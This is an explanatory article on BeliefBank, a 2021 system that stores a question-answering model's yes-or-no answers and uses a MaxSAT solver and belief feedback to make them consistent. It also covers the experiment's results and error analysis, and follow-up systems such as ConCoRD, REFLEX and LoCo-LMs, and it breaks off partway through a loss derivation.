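# BeliefBank: an external belief memory for consistent question answering

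## How BeliefBank stores and corrects a model's answers

BeliefBank is a question-answering system that pairs a language model with a separate record of the model's answers. Nora Kassner, Oyvind Tafjord, Hinrich Schütze and Peter Clark developed it in 2021 at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and at LMU Munich. The language model answers yes-or-no questions about everyday facts. The system stores each answer as a sentence marked true or false, checks the stored answers against a set of general rules, and reverses those that fit badly with the others. It also adds stored answers to later questions as context for the model.

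*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem it addresses with a model that answers no when asked whether a swallow is a fish, but yes when asked whether a swallow has gills. Nothing in the model compares the two answers, because each comes from a separate query. They conflict only when combined with the knowledge that an animal with gills is probably a fish, which is a rule of thumb with exceptions such as tadpoles and crabs.

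Such contradictions make it hard to tell what a model takes to be true. In her doctoral thesis, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, Kassner (2025) uses a simple working test in which a model believes a sentence if it generates that sentence or answers yes when asked about it. She warns readers not to take the human word "belief" too literally. Even by this test, if a model denies that something is a fish but affirms that it has gills, an observer can't tell what it would answer next. Larger models still have this problem. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave recent open models sets of related questions about a shared list of premises. With a baseline method, the answers could all be true together in only 56 percent of the sets. This rose to 94 percent when the researchers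 used a logic solver to check each new answer against the earlier ones and asked the model to repair any contradictions.

Kassner was a doctoral student of Schütze's when she proposed the idea, and Clark had offered her an internship. According to the thesis, the four designed the model together, and she wrote the code, built the dataset and ran the evaluation. A first draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), came out in April 2021. Kassner and colleagues published the finished paper that November at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference.

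### Why retraining had not solved it

Several groups had tried to train contradictions out of models. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, in *Are Red Roses Red?* (2019), wrote a program that turns a question and its answer into a second pair that must follow from the first. If the answer to "How many birds?" is 1, then the answer to "Are there 2 birds?" is no. They added such pairs to the training data of three models that answer questions about pictures. The models' answers were consistent with the program's implications 72 to 75 percent of the time before retraining and 94 to 95 percent afterwards. On implications that crowdworkers had written in their own way, consistency rose only from 72–74 percent to 76–78 percent. Most of the improvement was therefore tied to the program's patterns.

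Another approach keeps the training examples unchanged but adds a penalty for breaking logical rules. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used it in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. If one sentence contradicts a second, the second must also contradict the first. Their baseline model broke that rule in about 60 percent of the cases where it applied. The penalty sharply reduced violations, partly because the model answered "neutral" much more often. But it had little effect on violations of another rule: if a first sentence implies a second, and the second contradicts a third, the first must contradict the third. The model broke this rule in 49.6 percent of such cases before training with the penalty and in 46.5 percent after. Accuracy on the standard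 tests stayed about the same.

In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020), combining the two methods gave the best results. Consistency violations fell from 12.0 to 5.8 percent on one dataset, from 19.2 to 10.3 percent on another, and from 65.2 to 7.2 percent on a third. Accuracy rose by one to five points.

This is real progress, but Kassner and colleagues pointed out in their April draft that all three methods apply the rules only during training. Nothing checks the finished model's answers against them, so any contradiction that survived training reaches the user. Retraining also needs expensive data and can damage a model's performance on other tasks. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) later returned to this approach, fine-tuning models on BeliefBank's own rules and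 beating a baseline that involved no training.

Kassner and her co-authors returned to an idea from 1959, when John McCarthy proposed a program that would store its beliefs as explicit statements and reason about what follows from them. In the 1980s, researchers built systems that tracked which beliefs depended on which others, so that a program could withdraw one and see which others it also had to withdraw. Those systems stored beliefs as formal structures, whereas a language model can produce thousands of beliefs in ordinary English, though with many errors. The closest precedent for correcting those errors came from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. In 2013, Jay Pujara and colleagues took noisy facts that software had extracted, each with a confidence score, and looked for the version of the database that best fitted a set of constraints. BeliefBank does much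 the same with a language model's output.

### Beliefs, constraints and consistency

BeliefBank stores each belief as a record containing a sentence, a label (true or false) and a strength between 0 and 1. For example, ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) represents a fairly strong belief that a poodle is a dog. A false label represents belief in the sentence's negation, so ("a poodle is a bird", false, 0.9) represents the belief that a poodle is not a bird. The BeliefBank itself is the whole collection of these records.

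The strength of a belief comes from Macaw, a freely available question-answering model that Tafjord and Clark (2021), in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, built on Google's T5. Given a list of possible answers, Macaw can score each one by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the pieces of text that make up the answer. For BeliefBank the options are "yes" and "no", and the score of the chosen one becomes the strength of the belief. The score measures how likely the model is to produce that word in a given context, and it depends a good deal on the context. In one of Tafjord and Clark's examples, "whale" scores 0.007 as the largest animal in the world when the question stands alone, and 0.999 when the question lists whale, mouse and elephant as the choices.

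A constraint is a weighted rule that links two sentences, a condition and a conclusion. The system incurs the weight as a penalty if the condition holds and the conclusion fails. An example is "If X is a dog, then X has a tail", with weight 0.8, where X can be a poodle, a beagle or any other dog. A conclusion can also be negative. To express that nothing is both a bird and a fish, BeliefBank uses two rules: if X is a bird, X is not a fish, and if X is a fish, X is not a bird. All the constraints over a set of sentences form a constraint graph, with the sentences as nodes and the rules as links between them.

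With these pieces in place, consistency becomes something to count. A constraint applies when the memory's labels make its condition hold. A rule about dogs has no bearing on a pine, and counting it as satisfied would flatter the system. So the measure looks only at the constraints that apply, and asks what share of them fail:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{number of constraints whose condition holds but whose conclusion fails}}{\text{number of constraints whose condition holds}}$$

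Consistency is then 1 − τ. BeliefBank adapts τ from Li and colleagues, who count a group of related examples as one violation if it breaks any rule. BeliefBank instead counts each rule separately, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable. The measure also does not depend on whether the beliefs are true. A memory that holds false beliefs about swallows scores 1 as long as they break none of the supplied rules.

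### The solver

BeliefBank tries to break as few rules as possible while also overturning as few of the model's answers as possible. These aims conflict. The system could easily satisfy every rule by relabelling sentences freely, but the result might have little to do with the model's answers. To weigh both aims on the same scale, BeliefBank treats each answer as a constraint too. If the model answered with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, labelling that sentence false adds a penalty of 0.9, just as breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight.

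For any proposed set of labels, the total cost is

$$\text{cost}=\lambda\times(\text{strengths of the answers overturned})+(\text{weights of the rules broken})$$

where each bracket is a sum. The factor λ (lambda) sets the exchange rate between the two. A large λ makes the model's answers expensive to change, so the memory stays close to what the model answered. A small λ lets the rules win more often. Some such factor is necessary because the two kinds of number have different origins. One is a probability from a neural network, the other a judgement about how reliable a generalisation is, and there is no reason to expect 0.8 to mean the same in both.

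Kassner and colleagues tuned λ on a part of their data that they kept out of the later test. They set the rule weights in a similar way, trying a grid of values on 1,072 facts about seven entities and keeping those that gave the most accurate memory after the solver had run. In the April draft, they had first asked crowdworkers to rate each rule on a scale from "always" to "never". The published version instead uses two weights, one for ordinary rules and exclusivity rules and another for weaker rules that run backwards, from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail. Without the backward rules, a memory could satisfy every ordinary rule by labelling everything false, since a rule whose condition never holds can never fail. The tuning means that some labelled facts shape the system, even though Kassner and colleagues train no model on them.

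Finding the set of labels with the lowest total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem. MaxSAT extends the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to determine whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list hold, where each clause has the form "this is true, or that is false, or ...". MaxSAT deals with lists where that may be impossible. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes the general weighted form, in which some clauses are hard and must hold, while others are soft and carry weights. The task is to make the total weight of the broken soft clauses as small as possible. In BeliefBank both the beliefs and the rules are soft, so even the rule that nothing is both a bird and a fish can be broken if keeping it would mean breaking clauses with more total weight.

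The translation into clauses is short. A belief becomes a clause with a single sentence in it:

`0.9 "a poodle is a dog"`

A rule takes one extra step. "If a poodle is a dog, then it has a tail" fails in exactly one situation, when the poodle is a dog and has no tail. That is the same as requiring that the poodle has a tail or is not a dog, which the authors write with a minus sign for "not":

`0.8 "a poodle has a tail" -"a poodle is a dog"`

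The system represents each sentence as a number, because the solver doesn't need the English text. It sends the list of clauses to Z3, a general-purpose solver by Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, which returns the labels with the lowest total penalty. The system then updates the BeliefBank wherever a label differs from the stored one.

### A worked example

In one error that Kassner and her colleagues found, their model classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The weights in this example are illustrative, and λ is set to 1. The model has answered yes when asked whether a pine is a tree (0.95), a plant (0.9) and a vertebrate (0.8). The three rules, each with weight 1.0, are that a tree is a plant, a plant is not a vertebrate, and a vertebrate is not a plant.

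Three sentences allow eight combinations of labels, few enough to price by hand.

| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Answers overturned | Rules broken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.80 | 0 | **0.80** |
| false | true | false | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| false | false | true | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| true | false | true | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.90 |
| true | true | true | 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
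| false | false | false | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| true | false | false | 1.70 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| false | true | true | 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.95 |

Keeping all the model's answers gives a penalty of 2.0, because they break both exclusivity rules. (The two rules are identical when written as clauses, so in practice an exclusive pair carries double weight.) Dropping "plant" resolves that conflict but breaks the rule that trees are plants, since the pine is still a tree. The penalty is then 1.9, with 0.9 for the overturned answer and 1.0 for the broken rule. Dropping "tree" as well removes the new conflict but overturns two confident answers, for a penalty of 1.85. Dropping only "vertebrate" breaks no rules and has a penalty of 0.8. The solver returns this option because its penalty is the lowest, and in this case it is also correct.

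Consistency rises from 1/3 to 1. At the start, all three rules apply, but only "a tree is a plant" is satisfied. Afterwards, the pine is no longer labeled a vertebrate, so the rule about vertebrates stops applying, and the other two rules are satisfied.

The belief that a pine is a tree can determine which answer the solver keeps. Suppose the model had been more confident in "vertebrate" (0.95) than in "plant" (0.9). With only those two beliefs in memory, the solver would drop "plant" because doing so carries the smaller penalty, leaving the memory consistent but wrong. Once "a pine is a tree" is also in memory, dropping "plant" carries a penalty of at least 1.85 and dropping "vertebrate" only 0.95, so the solver keeps "plant". This is why the solver runs over the whole memory instead of settling each clash as it arises. Several weak rules can also add up to outweigh a correct answer, and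 the paper reports errors of this kind.

The example also shows how λ affects the result. The penalty for dropping "vertebrate" is 0.8 × λ, while the penalty for leaving the beliefs unchanged is always 2.0. When λ is above 2.5, leaving the contradiction in place has the lower penalty, so BeliefBank still records the pine as a vertebrate.

The system receives questions in batches. After each batch, the solver runs again on all the model's original answers so far, rather than on its own earlier corrections. A label it reversed when the memory was small can therefore return to the original once there is more evidence.

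### Feeding beliefs back into questions

The solver changes stored beliefs after the model has answered. The second mechanism, feedback, is meant to improve the answer itself by adding stored beliefs to the question. In the swallow example, the system finds the stored belief "a swallow is a fish", labelled false. It turns this into a plain sentence and puts it before the question, so the model receives something like "CONTEXT Swallows are not fish. QUERY Do swallows have gills?" The model now answers no. The system stores this answer with the model's confidence in it, and can use it as context for later questions.

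The memory usually holds more than one belief, so the system has to choose which to use. It picks three, a number set by trial, and the paper compares two ways of picking them. The simpler policy takes three beliefs at random about the subject of the question. For a question about a poodle's tail, it might take useful beliefs about poodles or irrelevant ones, such as that a poodle is not a fish.

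The other policy uses the constraint graph to find beliefs that bear on the question. For the question "Is a poodle an animal?", the system supposes first that the answer is yes and then that it is no, and each time looks for stored beliefs that would clash with that answer under the rules. Answering no would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", since dogs and mammals are animals, so both sentences are strong candidates for the context. The system ranks the clashes from both suppositions together and takes the three strongest. If it finds no relevant belief, it uses a random one about poodles. The model therefore sees the beliefs that a wrong answer would contradict before it answers. If one of those beliefs is wrong, it pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

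In the April draft, feedback meant re-asking questions the model had already answered, with other beliefs as context. The published version applies feedback to new questions as they arrive, which is closer to how a system in use would receive them. Feedback also works together with the solver, because once the solver has corrected the memory, the beliefs added to the next question are the corrected ones. In the 2021 experiment, this combination gave the most accurate memory.

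BeliefBank does not change the parameters of Macaw, the underlying model. The weights that the authors tune apply to the rules and the answers. Any improvement over time comes from the memory and the wording of the questions. Without them, Macaw would again answer yes when asked whether a swallow has gills. After a correction, the memory can record a belief as "false" while the model still answers "true", which raises the question of whether such an entry counts as something the model believes.

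BeliefBank puts extra sentences in front of a question, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages. Macaw learned to use context from such text, because the context slot held a passage or search results during its training. But a retrieval system brings in outside material, which may include facts the model never saw in training, while BeliefBank's memory starts empty and fills with the model's own answers, which the solver may then revise. Self-Talk, a 2020 method by Vered Shwartz and colleagues, is more similar to BeliefBank. In Self-Talk, a model generates and answers related questions before answering the main one, but it creates those questions from templates each time, while BeliefBank selects from a lasting store. The only outside knowledge about poodles enters BeliefBank through the rules, which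 the authors compiled using existing databases and a good deal of checking by hand.

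## The 2021 experiment: data, results and errors

To test whether the memory improves on the model's own answers, Kassner and her co-authors built a dataset about animals and plants. It contains sentences they knew to be true or false and rules that connect those sentences.

### Rules and facts

Most of the rules came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge with entries such as "dog, has a, tail". Kassner and colleagues picked 121 general concepts that each appear in it more than 100 times, leaving out plurals, obscure terms and ambiguous words such as "bat". For each concept they collected six types of entry, covering its category, parts, material, properties, abilities and what it belongs to. A template turned each entry into a rule ("if X is a dog, X has a tail"), and the researchers removed the false ones by hand, leaving 1,836 rules.

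Another 776 rules express that two categories exclude each other. The researchers also used WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, for these rules. They assumed that categories directly under the same heading never overlap, which is roughly true, and wrote two rules for each of 388 pairs. That brings the total to 2,612 rules.

The total doesn't include the backward rules, which Kassner and colleagues added to discourage the solver from labelling everything false. An all-false memory would get most answers right, because about 90 percent of the sentences in the data are false, according to Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. It would also satisfy the backward rules, since nothing in it has a tail, but the rules penalize changes that lead towards it. If the solver labels "a poodle is a dog" false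 and keeps "a poodle has a tail" true, it breaks the backward rule about tails, unless it also labels the poodle as some other animal that has one.

To produce the facts, the researchers replaced X throughout the rules with a particular animal or plant, such as a poodle. They labelled by hand the sentences that no other sentence implied, then used the rules to derive further labels. For example, if a poodle is a dog, it has a tail and is not a bird. They call the results "silver" labels because the rules have exceptions and some labels may be wrong. This gave 12,525 labelled sentences for 85 animals and plants, separate from the 1,072 used for tuning.

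Other sources give different counts. The Allen Institute for AI's *Datasets* page still lists BeliefBank with 4,998 facts and 12,147 constraints, the figures from the April draft. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports 12,636 facts in the released test set. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* reports that applying the general rules to each entity in that set produces 169,913 specific rules, or about 13 for every fact, so a wrong answer has many chances to conflict with another answer.

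The facts and rules share the same simple wording, so a program can easily tell when a rule applies. This is harder with ordinary questions. Kassner and her co-authors quote an exchange in which a model agreed that oxygen is colorless, then said its color was blue. The model also said that the gas plants produce is oxygen, but gave the color of "the gas plants produce" as green. To catch that contradiction, a system would first have to work out that the questions are about the same gas, a problem the experiment leaves out.

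### Results

The model was the T5-large version of Macaw, which has 770 million parameters. The researchers gave it the test questions in ten batches and scored the whole memory after each one. They measured accuracy as F1 on the true statements, which combines precision (the share of statements labelled true that are true) with recall (the share of true statements that are labelled true). A memory that labelled every statement false would get about 90 percent of the answers right on Calanzone and colleagues' split, but its F1 would be zero.

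| System | F1 after batch 1 | F1 after batch 10 | Consistency after batch 1 | Consistency after batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| On-topic feedback | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

The solver made the largest difference. Its F1 lead over the raw model grew from 3.1 points after the first batch to 16.5 after the last, as new answers gave it more evidence about old ones. Adding relevant feedback brought the final gain to 17.3 points, but feedback helped mostly while the memory was small. The combined system was 3.8 points ahead of the solver alone after four batches and only 0.8 at the end.

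Accuracy and consistency did not always rise together. On-topic feedback, which puts randomly chosen beliefs about the same animal or plant in front of the question, raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. This is possible because consistency is the share of applicable rules that the memory satisfies. When the model stops affirming that a poodle is a plant, the rules about plants no longer apply to poodles, including the ones that the memory satisfied. The memory then has fewer errors, but the share of satisfied rules can stay the same.

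Relevant feedback, which uses the beliefs that a wrong answer would contradict, raised consistency by 8.5 points. But agreeing with earlier answers is useful only if those answers are right, and relevant feedback ended only 1.7 points of F1 above on-topic feedback, after being slightly behind it from the second batch to the sixth.

In another test, the researchers first collected Macaw's raw answers to all the questions, then asked every question again with relevant beliefs chosen from all the other answers as context. This version had far more beliefs to choose from than the batch-by-batch system had at the start, but it reached an F1 of only 74.5. Kassner and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the context. In the batch-by-batch system, feedback improves some early answers, which then provide better context for later questions. The version that re-asks everything at once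 uses the raw answers as context, errors included.

In the April draft, the same procedure of re-asking questions with relevant context raised F1 from 73.3 to 88.3, a gain of 15 points compared with about 5 in the published version. The draft used a related model called MAQAw, 27 entities and more than four times as many rules, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. The methods ranked the same in both versions, with the solver ahead of feedback and the combination best. In the draft, the solver reached an F1 of 91.9 and the combination reached 93.4.

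The researchers also tried a small amount of human help. After the first batch, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the memory, six on average, and the solver-only system then continued. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points, on top of the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. The researchers call this result preliminary, but it suggests that a few early corrections can spread through the rules to other beliefs.

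### Where the errors came from

Macaw's main fault was answering yes too often. It affirmed about 98 percent of the true statements (its recall), but only about 54 percent of its yes answers were correct (its precision). If 90 percent of the sentences are false, these figures imply that it wrongly affirmed roughly 9 percent of the false ones. Some of these errors were bizarre, such as agreeing that a poodle is a bathroom. In the draft, MAQAw agreed that a poodle is made of "fermented milk and bacteria".

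Kassner and colleagues suggest that the true statements were easy because they are simple facts about common things, which the model had probably seen in training. Few texts discuss false statements such as "a poodle is a bathroom". A few mistakes may have come from ambiguity instead. For example, the draft mentions a fish called the black swallower, which may be why the model took a swallow for a fish.

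The solver is well suited to this pattern of errors, because a false yes tends to contradict several true ones, and the exclusivity rules are designed to detect such contradictions. But the solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this. Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and the backward rules treat each of these as weak evidence that a rat is a cat.

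The rule "a cat is a feline" should have prevented the mistake, since the model, according to the draft, correctly denied that a rat is a feline. But that rule has a finite weight, like all the others. Suppose, with illustrative numbers and λ set to 1, that the model's confidence that a rat is not a cat is 0.9 and the feline rule has weight 1.0. Changing the answer to "a rat is a cat" then carries a penalty of 1.9. If four backward rules with weight 0.5 each fail for as long as the rat is not a cat, keeping the original answer carries a penalty of 2.0, so the solver changes it. The rules that discourage an all-false memory can therefore also create false beliefs. A heavier feline rule would fix this case, but Kassner and colleagues found that the system stayed sensitive to the number of rules and their weights even after automatic tuning.

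A different weakness of feedback is that the order of the questions matters, because an early mistake can spoil a later answer that the model would have got right by itself. At one point the memory held the wrong belief that a poodle is not a mammal. With that sentence in the context, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog, although it had answered correctly without context.

### Why feedback might help

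It is surprising that feedback works, since the added sentences come from the model's own answers. Kassner and her co-authors can only guess why. The added sentences may draw the model's attention to relevant facts, as when "a swallow is not a fish" comes before a question about gills. They may also clarify what a word means, as when a sentence saying that a swallow has wings shows that "swallow" refers to the bird.

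The April draft suggests a less favorable explanation. Most stored beliefs are negative, so most of the added sentences contain the word "not", and this alone may make the model less likely to answer yes. Because the model's main error is wrongly answering yes, that would raise F1 regardless of the sentences' content.

A check in the published paper counts against negation as the main explanation, although the paper doesn't use it that way. The check used random beliefs about other animals and plants as feedback, and most of these should be negative as well. F1 was about 72, which the paper treats as no real change from the raw model, while beliefs about the right entity raised it to 77.8. Negation may contribute a little, but most of the benefit seems to depend on whether the added sentences are about the right entity.

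### The overlap between rules and labels

Part of the 16.5-point gain in accuracy may measure agreement with the solver's rules rather than correctness. The researchers labelled only the starting sentences by hand and derived the other labels from the same implication and exclusivity rules that they gave to the solver. Changes that bring the memory closer to the rules therefore also bring it closer to the labels, even where both are wrong. Suppose the rules included "if X is a bird, X can fly". The derived label for "a penguin can fly" would then be "true". If Macaw correctly answered no and the solver reversed the answer, the score would count this as an improvement. The paper doesn't give a separate score for the hand-labelled sentences, which would have helped to show how large this effect is.

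Still, the overlap can't explain the whole result. The solver had no access to the test labels, and the rules alone don't determine them. A memory that consistently treated a poodle as a kind of pine could also satisfy the rules. To get close to the right labels, the solver needs a model whose initial answers are mostly right. On-topic feedback also gained its 8.5 points without using any rules, and many of Macaw's errors, like the one about the bathroom, would count as errors by any standard.

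Mitchell and colleagues provide further evidence. They had a separate language model estimate the rules, and against the same silver labels, the estimated rules led to a higher F1 than the hand-made ones (91.4 compared with 86.2). If the score mainly rewarded agreement with the hand-made rules, those rules should have scored higher. However, their raw Macaw-large model scored 83.1, far above the 69.3 in the 2021 experiment, and they don't explain the difference. The hand-made rules raised that score by only about three points, so the size of the 2021 gain may depend a good deal on the setup.

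The consistency scores are weaker evidence than the F1 scores. They measure how well the answers satisfy the same rules that the solver is designed to satisfy, so the 96 percent score mainly confirms that the solver works. Relevant feedback also uses the rules to choose its context. On-topic feedback, the only method not to use them, did not improve consistency.

The raw model's 72.5 percent is also hard to interpret because, as Kassner and colleagues note in the April draft, the rules come from outside and the model may never have learned some of them. A model that takes a swallow to be both a bird and a fish contradicts itself only if it also accepts that nothing can be both. Otherwise it lacks a fact about animals, and its answers conflict only with what the researchers know. Telling these cases apart would require asking the model about the rules too, which the experiment did not do.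 In the published paper, Kassner and colleagues leave out this caveat but propose asking the model questions such as "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" and treating the answers as beliefs. They expected this to add noise, but it would remove the work of collecting rules by hand.

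## Later systems that replace the hand-written rules

BeliefBank can check answers only on subjects for which someone has written rules. Its rules cover animals and plants, so it cannot check answers about capital cities or photographs. Later researchers also corrected a model's answers by comparing them with one another, but looked for other ways to supply or apply the rules.

### ConCoRD: rules from a second model

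In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University built ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection). It keeps Macaw as the question-answering model and a weighted MaxSAT solver to choose the final answers, but it gets its rules from an existing NLI model, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

Macaw, for instance, answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. To find such conflicts, ConCoRD uses a small language model to turn each question into a statement, such as "a sparrow has feet". The NLI model then compares the statements in pairs and gives a probability for each relation it finds. ConCoRD discards the relations below a confidence threshold and passes the rest to the solver.

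The solver's penalties also differ from BeliefBank's. If Macaw gives an answer with probability *p*, and the NLI model gives a relation probability *q*, the basic penalties are

$$\text{overturning the answer}=\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{breaking the relation}=(1-\beta)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$$

where β sets the balance between the two, much as λ does in BeliefBank. Leaving β aside, overturning an answer costs 4.6 at a probability of 0.99, 2.2 at 0.9 and nothing at 0.5. BeliefBank would charge 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5. ConCoRD therefore gives up a doubtful answer much more readily than a confident one.

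Like BeliefBank, ConCoRD has to discourage the solver from rejecting an implication's condition just to satisfy the implication. It applies half the usual penalty when an implication holds only because its condition is false. This adjustment raised F1 from 88.6 to 93.1 on the three-billion-parameter version of Macaw, but only from 90.9 to 91.4 on Macaw-large.

On the BeliefBank data, ConCoRD's estimated rules raised Macaw-large's F1 to 91.4, more than the hand-made rules did. The hand-made rules gave slightly higher consistency (93.4 percent against 92.0), as expected, since they also define that score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than strictly following a fixed list. For example, an NLI model can evaluate a link for a particular animal, whereas a general rule also applies to the exceptions.

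ConCoRD's individual corrections were far from reliable. With the larger of the two Macaw models, it improved 723 answers and made 277 worse. F1 ranged from 89.2 to 93.1 depending on the NLI model, and the best NLI model for BeliefBank was not the best for other tasks. For Macaw-large, F1 was 89.2 with contradictions alone and 82.7 with implications alone, the latter slightly below the raw model. For the larger model, implications were more useful than contradictions.

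The paper doesn't explain the raw model's score of 83.1, even in its appendices, but the score seems repeatable, because Calanzone and colleagues later measured 81 using ConCoRD's question templates. Those templates may explain the gap from the 2021 score, since Macaw's answers depend heavily on context, but neither group tested this.

ConCoRD can also choose among several possible answers. In one illustration, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. The NLI model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's next choice. On questions about photographs, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of two models from 65.6 to 70.6 percent and from 78.4 to 80.4 percent, without hand-written rules about the pictures. But it corrects one batch of questions at a time and lacks BeliefBank's lasting memory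 and feedback.

### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), by the BeliefBank team with Ashish Sabharwal and Kyle Richardson, introduced REFLEX, a system that takes its rules from the question-answering model itself. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons, checks whether the model accepts them, and then looks for conflicts. It is built on Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to produce sentences that together imply a given statement.

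One of their questions is what heating ice will do, and the correct option is that it will leave a puddle. REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts Entailer for reasons. For the puddle statement, Entailer generates two: heating ice will make it melt, and melting will result in a puddle. REFLEX then uses Entailer to check whether each reason is true and whether the two together imply the statement. It repeats the process for each reason, up to five levels deep.

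It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of each pair should be true. Another rule requires at least one answer option to be true, and a weaker rule discourages having more than one true option. The graph has over 350 nodes on average, and a MaxSAT solver finds the way to reduce the conflicts that has the lowest total penalty. In the ice example, Entailer had labeled the statement that heating ice leaves a puddle as false, although it had labeled both reasons as true and the step from them to the conclusion as valid. The solver changed the statement's label to true, which gave the right answer.

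Unlike BeliefBank's rules, rules in REFLEX can have several conditions. In the ice example, both reasons are needed to support the conclusion, so a system that compares sentences two at a time could miss the link.

Entailer's raw confidence scores cluster near 0 and 1, so REFLEX rescales them before solving. With the published settings, the penalty for reversing a belief with a raw score of 0.9 is about 0.41, but the penalty for breaking an Entailer rule with the same score is only 0.03. The penalty for breaking a rule rises to about 0.71 at a raw score of 0.99, so only rules with raw scores very close to 1 can do much to overturn beliefs.

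Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice science questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency: model alone | Consistency: REFLEX | Accuracy: model alone | Accuracy: REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but the number of correct answers changed by only about two on EntailmentBank, five on OBQA and two on QuaRTz. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the questions used to tune the system, but little of that gain carried over to the test questions.

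REFLEX's consistency scores are easier to interpret than BeliefBank's from 2021, which relied on rules that the model may never have learned. In REFLEX, the model proposes and scores the implications itself, and the remaining rules concern negations and competing options, so a broken rule is a conflict among the model's own answers. Removing the negation rules lowered consistency on the tuning questions the most, from 96.1 to 90.4 percent, while removing the implications lowered it to 93.8 percent.

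After solving, REFLEX deletes any rules that are still broken and gives the user the remaining graph as an explanation of how it reached its answer. Building the graph is slow because each call to Entailer takes about two seconds and a typical graph needs hundreds of calls. Kassner and colleagues estimate ten seconds per question if the calls run in parallel as far as possible, and several minutes if they run one after another. REFLEX doesn't carry the graph over to the next question, so its answers to separate questions can still contradict each other.

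### Why accuracy did not rise again

BeliefBank's solver raised F1 by 16.5 points, while REFLEX barely changed accuracy, partly because the two were scored differently. Every false yes lowered F1 in the 2021 evaluation, but a multiple-choice test only checks which option the model ranks highest. For example, a model might affirm that both giraffes and spiders give live birth but be more confident about giraffes. It would still get the multiple-choice question right, so correcting its answer about spiders would not raise REFLEX's accuracy.

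The consistency scores aren't comparable either. BeliefBank and REFLEX both calculate consistency as 1 − τ, but BeliefBank uses a fixed list of rules about animals and plants, while REFLEX uses a new set of rules for each question. So Entailer's score of 87 percent doesn't show that it was more consistent than Macaw, which scored 72.5 percent.

The source of the rules probably matters too. BeliefBank's hand-checked rules could supply knowledge that Macaw lacked, and they overlapped with the test labels. REFLEX uses only rules that Entailer generates, so they may share the errors they are supposed to correct. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, Kassner and colleagues attributed about 30 percent to a missing rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because Entailer never generated the fact that people have two. In roughly another 30 percent, the solver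 couldn't correct a false belief because the model's confidence in it was too high or there was too little evidence against it.

ConCoRD's results don't show which explanation matters more. It gained eight points of F1 without hand-made rules, but it was tested on BeliefBank's yes-or-no questions and took its rules from a separate model. Running REFLEX on the BeliefBank data would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

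### LoCo-LMs: rules built in by training

ConCoRD and REFLEX both need extra computation for each question. Calanzone and colleagues moved that work into training. Their logically consistent language models (LoCo-LMs) keep BeliefBank's hand-written rules but need no solver to answer questions. During training, a penalty called a loss pushes the model toward answers that satisfy the rules.

Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower (*A*), it is mortal (*B*). Let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probabilities that the model gives to each statement being true. The rule holds in three cases: both statements are true, only *B* is true, or neither is. If the two answers are treated as independent, the probability that the rule holds is

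$$p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)p_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)=1-p_A(1-p_B)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L=-\ln\bigl[1-p_A(1-p_B)\bigr]$$

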